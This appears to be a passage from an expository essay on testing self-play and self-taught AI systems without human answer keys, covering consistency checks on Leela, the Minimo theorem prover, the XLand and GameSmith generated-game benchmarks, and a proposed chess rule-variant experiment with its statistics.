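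*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* also reports a directly programmed neural network that scored 100% on Nim without using a table of positions. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning the rule from self-play, at least with the one type of network and the modest amount of search that Zhou and Riis used. They don't claim to have shown that self-play can never master the game.

Few games have such a formula. In chess, Go and shogi, nobody knows what perfect play is in the opening and middlegame (University of Alberta slides, 2024).

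### Catching contradictions in chess

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find mistakes without knowing the right answers. If the inputs to a set of questions, x₁, x₂, …, satisfy a relation P, then the true answers y₁, y₂, … must satisfy a relation Q. If a system's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

The researchers used four checks on Leela, which rates positions from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win):

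- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who should win. If Leela rates the position at 0.3 before the move, it should rate it at −0.3 afterwards, because the other player is now to move.
- *Recommended moves.* Playing the move that Leela considers best shouldn't change the evaluation much either.
- *Position mirroring.* If White and Black swap positions, and the other player is now to move, the evaluation should stay the same.
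- *Board transformations.* Without pawns or castling, the direction of the board doesn't matter. Leela should give the same evaluation after any rotation or reflection.

For the first three checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the fourth check they generated 200,000 at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation. The table shows how often its evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

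| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the differences are small. Some are probably harmless, since the search can reach slightly deeper once a move has been played. The transformation check also compares several versions of each position and records the largest difference, which gives Leela more chances to fail than the other checks do.

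The large differences are harder to excuse. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Search made Leela more consistent. With the network alone, 11.2% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. This fell to 0.2% with a search of 400 positions and 0.03% with 3,200. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures of the transformation check using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest differences. It found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling, so the failure rates depend heavily on how the test positions are chosen.

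### What a passed check can't show

A failed check proves that the system made a mistake. Suppose Leela rates two equivalent positions at 0.6 and −0.2. Whatever the correct evaluation is, at least one rating must be wrong by 0.4 or more, though we can't tell which.

Passing a check is very weak evidence that a program judges positions correctly. A program that rated every chess position at 0 would pass all four checks but be useless. A Go program that overlooked the danger to a ring of stones, as KataGo does, could pass a mirroring check by also overlooking the danger to the mirrored ring.

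Passing one kind of check doesn't mean a system will pass another. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts on questions whose right answers weren't yet known. When they told it to consider each question together with its negation, the share of serious contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of serious contradictions between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

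Consistency can't replace a measure of strength either. Fluri and colleagues gave two versions of Stockfish enough search to match Leela's strength. The version with a neural network changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 after 5.1% of recommended moves, compared with 1.6% for the older version, which used a hand-written evaluation function. The older version was probably more consistent because it needed far more search to reach the same strength.

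This method doesn't penalize a self-taught system for disagreeing with people. If Leela understands a pawn structure better than any grandmaster, its unusual evaluation is no more likely to fail a check than a conventional one, but Leela also gets no credit for that understanding. Three of the checks also used positions from human games, although this wasn't necessary. An examiner could run the same checks on positions from Leela's own games, which would remove the human choice of positions without requiring a new answer key.

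### Proofs from axioms alone

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms. It accepts any valid proof, so it won't mark one wrong for using an unfamiliar method.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that invents mathematical statements and tries to prove them. Its language model starts from random parameters and is never trained on human text. The researchers gave Minimo only the axioms of one field at a time: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory.

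The model writes a statement one symbol at a time, while a program blocks any symbol that can't lead to a well-formed statement. Even an untrained model therefore produces well-formed statements, though many are false. A tree search guided by the same model then looks for a proof.

If the search succeeds, Minimo measures the statement's difficulty by the probability that the model gave to the whole proof. If a proof has three steps and the model gave each a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of 0.125. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the proof's probability becomes 0.729, and the same statement counts as much easier. The model learns to write statements that it can prove but whose proofs it gives a low probability.

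At first, Minimo proved only about 10% to 20% of its statements. It also learns from failed searches, because it often proves other statements during them. For example, while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it might prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Training then treats the second statement as if it had been the goal. Without this step, Minimo ended up inventing only easy statements.

### Minimo's own problems and other people's

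Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo for five rounds, with 200 new statements in each. They first measured its progress on the statements it had invented. Later versions generally gave higher probabilities to proofs of new statements than earlier versions did, and the proofs became longer:

| Field | Average number of steps | Longest proof |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 → 5 | 4 → 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 → 4.21 | 5 → 11 |
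| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 | 4 → 7 |

These numbers show that Minimo was learning, but longer proofs don't have to mean deeper mathematics. Minimo can't use a theorem it has already proved as a step in a later proof, so it mostly made its statements harder by making them longer. The nine-step proof in group theory was for this statement, where *e* is the element that leaves others unchanged:

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

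Since multiplying by *e* changes nothing, this says little more than that *e* equals itself.

In a second test, Poesia and colleagues used theorems chosen by people: 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene, and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write formal proofs. Minimo hadn't seen any of them in training, but it proved more of them as training went on. It proved four of the logic theorems only after the last round, as well as the arithmetic theorem (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. The researchers had picked arithmetic theorems that Minimo could reasonably prove directly from the axioms, so the test doesn't measure whether it can prove theorems that need longer chains of results.

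Both tests checked whether each proof followed from the axioms, and they differed only in where the statements came from. The human theorems showed that Minimo had learned something people care about, but they couldn't show whether it could prove a theorem that nobody had thought to include. Minimo's own statements could include such a theorem, but two separately trained copies would set themselves different problems, so their scores wouldn't be directly comparable. Having each copy attempt the other's statements would give a fairer comparison, much like cross-play in Hanabi.

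In either test, failing to find a proof is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability, because the statement may be false or the search may have stopped too soon. Proof checking can establish an ability, whereas a consistency check can only establish an error.

### Finding theorems worth proving

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) treats Minimo and similar systems as a proof of principle that automated mathematical discovery is possible. It describes Minimo's criterion for an interesting problem as being "just on the threshold of solvability". That criterion needs no human judgement, but it allows the long and trivial statements that Minimo increasingly generated.

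Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that self-play with large language models has the same problem, because the part that invents theorems tends to produce artificially complicated ones. They represent theorems as points in a network and link those with similar meanings. If the network is well connected, a system that moves at random between linked theorems can exponentially increase the number it has proved. To keep the system from collecting endless variations on the same theorem, they propose a measure of how varied its training theorems are and a way to invent theorems that increases this variety.

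An examiner could use such a measure to choose test items without asking mathematicians what interests them. The measure would help avoid near-duplicates, but a varied set of theorems can still be unimportant. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) continues the work on systems that find theorems without human examples. A proof checker can confirm that the theorems these systems find are true, but deciding which ones matter requires another standard.

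## Held-out rule variants and an experiment to measure the gap

A *held-out rule variant* is a game with altered rules that was not part of the tested system's training. Nobody has played the new game, so there are no human moves to use as an answer key and no textbooks to take positions from, but the rules still determine who wins.

Researchers tested self-play agents on unfamiliar tasks well before anyone produced such variants in bulk. At first they wrote the tasks by hand.

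### Hide-and-seek and five hand-written tasks

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI agents that learned hide-and-seek through self-play in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders receive +1 while they are all out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents can move objects and lock them in place but get no reward for doing so.

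After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps far away. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfing" on it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first. A list of skills to test, written before the researchers saw this, would not have included box surfing.

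The hide-and-seek researchers wrote five tests that use the same objects and controls as the game. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from random parameters and with agents that had learned to seek out situations they had rarely encountered. All the agents received further training on four of the tests.

| Task | What the agent must do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
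|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
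| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random parameters, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had spent millions of games building shelters. This test alone would suggest that hide-and-seek had taught them nothing about building. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be easy to reuse. If so, the test correctly showed that the skill transferred poorly, but it couldn't show how well the agents built shelters in the original game.

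The researchers also tested agents from each stage of training. Scores on Lock and Return rose steadily and were 20% higher at the last stage than at the first. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which did not yet use tools, did about as well as later ones. These tasks therefore did not detect the most striking change in the agents' behaviour, the start of tool use.

Another test changed the game to include four to six hiders, or extra ramps or boxes, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. This is close to a test on rule variants, but the goal stayed the same, and the seekers came from the same training and also had to cope with the change.

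### XLand's generated games

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) also varied the goal. In their simulated world, XLand, a program builds goals by joining simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent", with "and" and "or". Each agent receives its own goal as an input, so it can play a new game without changes to its controls. The researchers trained five generations of agents, using earlier generations as opponents and partners for later ones.

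The main test set has 1,678 combinations of a world and a game. The agent plays each one with seven kinds of co-player, which makes 11,746 tasks, all held out of training. A program generated these tasks, but the researchers limited each goal to three options with at most three relations each so that a person could quickly understand it. The set therefore leaves out games too complicated for people to grasp quickly. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek.

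The final agent earned at least some reward in 95% of the generated tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that they were impossible. For example, some required making an uncooperative opponent hold an object, and in one the necessary object was out of reach. Excluding these tasks raises the figure to 100%. Checking only the failures for impossible tasks was reasonable, since any task the agent had solved was possible.

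But an agent can earn some reward while doing a task poorly. In one hand-written task, the agent has to keep a ball off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. A fourth-generation agent kept lifting the ball and dropping it, and earned reward only while the ball was falling. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and often trapped it against a wall. Both agents would count as having earned some reward. On the hand-written tasks, the final agent averaged 585 rewarded steps out of 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

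The researchers also report scores relative to the best mixture of their trained agents, and the final agent's median score was 112%. Scores can exceed 100% because the reference is an estimate that a better agent can beat. Unlike a chess tablebase, this reference can't show how far the agent is from perfect play.

An agent can still earn a reward based on the state of the world through a solution that nobody planned for. In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor, but there was no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. The researchers acknowledge that the throwing may have been a general habit rather than a search for a ramp, but the agent got its reward for reaching the pyramid either way.

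### Games written by a language model

To build GG-Bench, Verma, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, 2025) had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then the code to run them, at a cost of $1,162. They trained opponents for these games by self-play. The opponents played against random moves for the first 250,000 steps, then against randomly chosen earlier versions of themselves.

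Language models played against these self-taught agents after reading the rules. Ordinary models of the time won 7–9% of games, and models trained to reason at length won 31–36%. The scores compare a language model new to a game with an agent that has practised it, so they don't show how well the language model would play with similar practice.

Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed automatic checks, one of which tested whether a trained agent could beat the game. A game that self-play fails to learn, as it did with seven-heap Nim, would probably have failed that check. The researchers checked only ten games by hand to see whether the code matched the rulebook. If the two don't match, the language model is at a disadvantage, because it has read the wrong rules while its opponent has learned from the code.

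### How GameSmith checks its games

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also generates games with a language model, but checks the code more thoroughly. Every game uses one of three templates, based on SPIRAL's three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game. The template contains fixed code that assigns rewards and controls what each player can see. One copy of GPT-5 writes a description of a new game, and another writes the missing functions, such as those that determine which moves are legal and who has won.

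In Clampdown, a player captures an enemy stone by placing a stone on each side of it. In Bitwise XOR High, players bet on hands whose values come from the same column-by-column binary calculation that solves Nim. The final collection has 26 new games, from 80 proposals, plus the three original ones. Each game can have three kinds of variant:

- *Encoding* variants change how the game looks in text, such as the symbols or coordinates, but leave the game the same.
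- *Rule* variants change what is legal, what a move does or who wins. One example forbids taking the centre on the first move.
- *Size* variants change the size of the board, the deck or another part of the game.

There are 173 encoding variants, 86 rule variants and 77 size variants.

A program checks each variant by running it and the original game with the same random seed and moves. An encoding variant must always produce the same result as the original, while a rule variant must produce a different result at least once. The program also changes the opponent's hidden cards and confirms that the first player sees no difference until the cards are revealed.

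These checks don't show whether the code implements the game in the description, so a model from a different family, Qwen3-32B, writes a second version without seeing the first. If the two versions give different results in any of 60 shared games, the researchers reject the game. They also deliberately put faults into 30 versions of the original games, and the checks, including this comparison, caught all 30. Only the comparison caught faults that swapped winners and losers throughout.

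Both models could still misread a description in the same way. Li and colleagues checked ten games against their descriptions by hand, and eight matched exactly. Of the other two, one had an extra rule for ending the game. The other rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

They also measure how much a rule or size change matters by the share of games that end differently when both versions receive the same moves. For rule changes, this share ranges from 2% to 100%, with a median of 63%. But it doesn't measure how much the best *strategy* changes. A rule that takes effect in only 2% of random games could matter in most games between strong players, who would try to exploit it.

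### What self-play added to the benchmark scores

The language models in GameSmith first imitated Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then played against themselves. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation raised the average over 13 human-written benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play raised it to 64.9, so most of the improvement came before the model's own self-play.

The self-play stage also needed a new way to judge results. SPIRAL compares each result with a running average for that game, which is unreliable when there are hundreds of variants and each comes up only a few times. In GameSmith's method, CRAB, the model plays each selected variant five times. The expected result for one play is

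b = (4ȳ + 4m) / 8

where ȳ is the average result of the other four plays and *m* is a prediction from the variant's rules and size. If ȳ is 0.5 and *m* is 0.1, the expected result is 0.3, so a win counts as +0.7. (A further correction depends on the current position.)

| Model | After imitation | Self-play with SPIRAL's averages | Self-play with CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
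| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

The gains with CRAB range from 0.3 to 2.8 points. For each self-play model, the researchers chose one of several versions saved during training to report, but for the imitation models they always used the final version. If they chose by benchmark score, this could explain a gain as small as 0.3 points. It probably doesn't explain the gain on Qwen3-4B-Base, because that model stayed above its starting score at every check.

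### Results on 54 unseen variants

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models had improved at playing. They took one encoding, one rule and one size variant from each of 18 games, none of which the models had trained on. Each model played 40 games of every variant against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 20 from each side. They grouped these into best-of-three series and reported the share of series won. The table shows these results beside the benchmark averages for Qwen3-4B-Base, which appears to be the model they used.

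| Training | Benchmark average | Card games | Grid games | Trading games | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL games, imitation | 60.6 | 34.1% | 12.8% | 32.7% | 26.7% |
| SPIRAL games, then self-play | 62.5 | 36.2% | 18.4% | 51.0% | 33.5% |
| GameSmith games, imitation | 62.5 | 40.1% | 36.8% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GameSmith games, then self-play | 64.9 | 40.7% | 40.6% | 48.7% | 42.5% |

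When the two self-play models played each other, the GameSmith model won 62.7% of series. It seems to be the better player, but self-play is probably not the reason. The GameSmith model was already 13 points ahead after imitation, and its lead shrank to 9 points after self-play.

Self-play raised the share of series won by 2.8 points for the GameSmith model and 6.8 points for the SPIRAL model. On the benchmarks, the GameSmith model gained more, 2.4 points compared with 1.9. This difference in ranking may be due to chance, because a 2.8-point change in the share of series won is only about one standard error, even if we treat all 702 series as independent.

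The models in the two middle rows both average 62.5 on the human-written benchmarks, but their scores for playing the unseen variants differ by 6.2 points. The better player had learned only by imitation, while the other had also trained by self-play. We would expect the opposite if the benchmarks were missing an ability that comes from self-play.

The comparison also favours the GameSmith models because the variants come from GameSmith's own games. The GameSmith models had trained on other versions of all these games, while the SPIRAL models had trained on only three games. A third of the variants changed only the game's appearance, and the results don't separate these from the variants with new rules.

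Invalid moves also affect the results. After self-play, the SPIRAL model lost a quarter of its grid games because it chose an occupied square or ran out of space for its answer. Best-of-three series also exaggerate differences. Without draws, a player that wins a share *p* of its games wins p²(3 − 2p) of its series, so the overall results of 42.5% and 33.5% correspond to winning about 45% and 39% of individual games, a gap of 6 points instead of 9.

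All these models were also trained on human text and first learned the games from another language model, so the results can't show what a system learns from rules alone.

### What a rule change tests in an AlphaZero-type system

A language model reads the new rules before it plays, and an XLand agent receives its new goal as an input. A system like AlphaZero uses the rules directly only during search, when program code lists the legal moves, computes the resulting positions and scores finished games. Its network learned the effects of the rules only from the games it trained on. If an examiner changes the code, the search follows the new rules, but the network still evaluates positions as if the old rules applied.

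Suppose the new rule forbids castling in chess. The search stops considering castling, and the network's estimates will be somewhat wrong in positions where the king would normally castle to safety. Most of what the network learned still applies. Now suppose instead that the checkmated player wins. The network's value estimates then often have the wrong sign. The search can correct them only where it reaches the end of the game, so the program may play well in the last few moves and terribly before that.

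If a rule makes a previously bad move good, the search may not even look at it. In the search formula, a move that nobody has tried yet scores

U = k · P · √N

where P is its probability from the network and N is the number of simulations so far. Suppose *k* is 1, an untried move has a value of 0, and the favourite move has a value of 0.3. After 1,600 simulations, √N is 40, so the search will have tried the new move only if the network gives it a probability of at least about 0.8%. With a probability of 0.1%, the move would have to wait for about 90,000 simulations.

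A network without search cannot play some variants well. If a position has one best move under the old rules and another under the new ones, a network whose only input is the position must give the same answer in both games. A low score would then reflect missing information rather than a lack of ability. With search, the score depends on how much of the network's knowledge still applies and how quickly the search can correct the rest.

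### A proposed experiment

We could test whether a human-written suite misses abilities learned through self-play by comparing two systems that get the same score on it but learned in different ways. The numbers in this proposal are assumptions. The experiment uses chess because it has plenty of human games, established test suites and exact tablebases.

One system would learn from rules alone. The other would learn to predict the moves and results of human games. Both would have the same network design and the same search. The experiment would then have four steps:

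1. Before training, researchers choose and publish the human-written suite, the rule-based tests, the number of games and the method of analysis.
2. They train each system five times from different random starts and save many versions along the way.
3. They pair self-taught versions with human-trained versions that score the same on the suite.
4. They compare the members of each pair on the rule-based tests.

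The rule-based tests would include tablebase positions, games of ordinary chess and 54 rule variants. A program could generate the variants from a list of possible rule changes and pick 54 at random. Checks like GameSmith's would help make sure the code is right. People would still write the list, but they wouldn't choose individual variants that they expected to favour one system.

The analysis can use a simple equation:

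T = a + b·S + c·M

T is the result on a rule-based test, S is the score on the human-written suite, and M is 1 for the self-taught system and 0 for the human-trained one. If the suite captures everything the rule-based test measures, *c* should be zero, because knowing the training method shouldn't help predict T once we know S. A nonzero *c* means the suite misses something. When the two systems play each other, the equivalent of a nonzero *c* is the self-taught system winning more or less than 50% of the points.

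### A false gap from imperfect matching

Matching alone can create a gap if the suite scores are noisy. Suppose a suite measures exactly the right ability but with a random error of 5 points. The human-trained versions average 50 in ability and the self-taught ones average 60, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group.

We choose one version from each group, both with a score of 55. The human-trained version scored above its group's average, partly through luck, and its expected ability is only 52.5. The self-taught version was probably a little unlucky, and its expected ability is 57.5. We would therefore expect them to differ by 5 points on an independent test, even though the suite missed no abilities.

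With a random error of 1 point, the false gap would be only about 0.4 points. The suite therefore needs enough items to give a precise score. Researchers could also match the systems on half of the items and check that their scores still agree on the other half.

The suite must also not be too easy, because a gap caused by a ceiling effect would show only that the suite needs harder items of the same kind.

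### What to keep the same

Search has to be the same when the systems take the suite and when they take the rule-based tests. If the researchers matched bare networks and then let them search, a gap might show only that one network guides a search better. They should run the whole comparison twice, once without search and once with a fixed number of simulations, and match the systems separately each time. (The version without search would exclude variants in which the network would need to know the new rules.)

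Both systems can have the same computing power during the tests, but equalising it in training is harder because self-play has to generate its own games. Giving both the same amount in training would also usually leave them with different suite scores. It would help to add a third system that learns to predict the moves in the self-taught system's games, just as the human-trained one learns from human games. If the third system did as well as the self-taught one, the difference between the self-taught and human-trained systems would come from the games rather than from the process of self-play.

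All the systems should receive the same input, including any information about recent moves. The variants should keep the same board and pieces, since the network's input might have no way to represent a new kind of piece. A few variants could change only the appearance of the position, such as by mirroring the board. If the systems differ much on these, at least one is sensitive to format.

Neither system should train on the variants or on similar rules. Even then, positions from a variant may be more familiar to the self-taught system, because its early games include positions that people avoid. I would not remove this difference if it comes from self-play itself, since it may be part of what the human-written suite misses. Researchers could estimate how unusual each position is for each system and report results for familiar and unfamiliar positions separately.

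### How precise the result would be

Suppose one matched pair plays 40 games of each variant, with each system moving first in half of them. If the win rate is near 50% and we ignore draws, chance gives the result on one variant a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 points.

The true win rate will also differ between variants, because some rule changes will suit one system better. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average over 54 variants is then

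√((15² + 7.9²) / 54) ≈ 2.3 points.

A 95% confidence interval would extend about 4.6 percentage points on either side of the result. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6.5 percentage points, equivalent to a win rate of 56.5% or a lead of 45 Elo points.

Playing 400 games of each variant instead of 40 would reduce the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.1 points. Spreading the original 2,160 games over 216 variants, with ten games each, would reduce it to 1.5 points.

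That assumes the variants are independent. If they came in 18 groups of three, as GameSmith's do, and the variants in each group all favoured the same system to the same degree, the standard error would be 3.7 points. Treating all 2,160 games as independent would give 1.1 points, which is far too small.

Training runs also differ. If the gap varies by 5 points from one matched pair of networks to another, a single pair estimates the gap between the two training methods with a standard error of 5.5 points. With five independent pairs, each playing all the games, the standard error falls to about 3.1 points. Training more pairs would therefore be a better use of resources than playing more games between the same two networks.

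### What each result would show

If the self-taught systems win clearly more than half of the points on the variants, the human-written suite has missed something they are better at. Their results in ordinary chess would help identify what it missed. If they win 60% of the points in both ordinary chess and the variants, the suite probably underrates their general strength, and we would have no evidence of a special ability to handle new rules. If they win 50% in ordinary chess and 60% on the variants, the ability the suite missed probably has more to do with adapting to new rules.

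Researchers could then look for the faulty part of the suite by repeating the matching on the same positions, with computed or carefully checked answers in place of human moves. If the gap disappears, the old answer key was the problem. If it remains, they could add positions from the self-taught system's own games. If the gap then disappears, the suite had left out positions that matter.

For a suite that uses human moves as its answer key, the first result is fairly predictable. The self-taught network would probably agree with people less often, as AlphaGo Zero's did, so researchers would have to match it with an earlier and probably weaker version of the human-trained network. The self-taught network would very likely win, at least in the ordinary game. The experiment is more informative for a suite with sound answers, where people influence only the choice of positions.

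If the human-trained systems win instead, the suite has missed something they learned from people. This could happen if imitating people gives the search a wider range of plausible moves to explore, as the developers of the first AlphaGo suspected, and the extra moves help when the rules change.

A result close to 50% is good evidence for the suite only if the interval is narrow. An interval from 48% to 52% would rule out all but small average differences on this kind of variant, while one from 40% to 60% would leave open a sizable advantage for either side. Even with a narrow interval, the self-taught systems could be winning easily on some variants and losing badly on others, since these differences can cancel out in the average. Researchers should report the spread between variants as well as the average, and play new games on the most extreme variants to check that the differences weren't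 due to chance.
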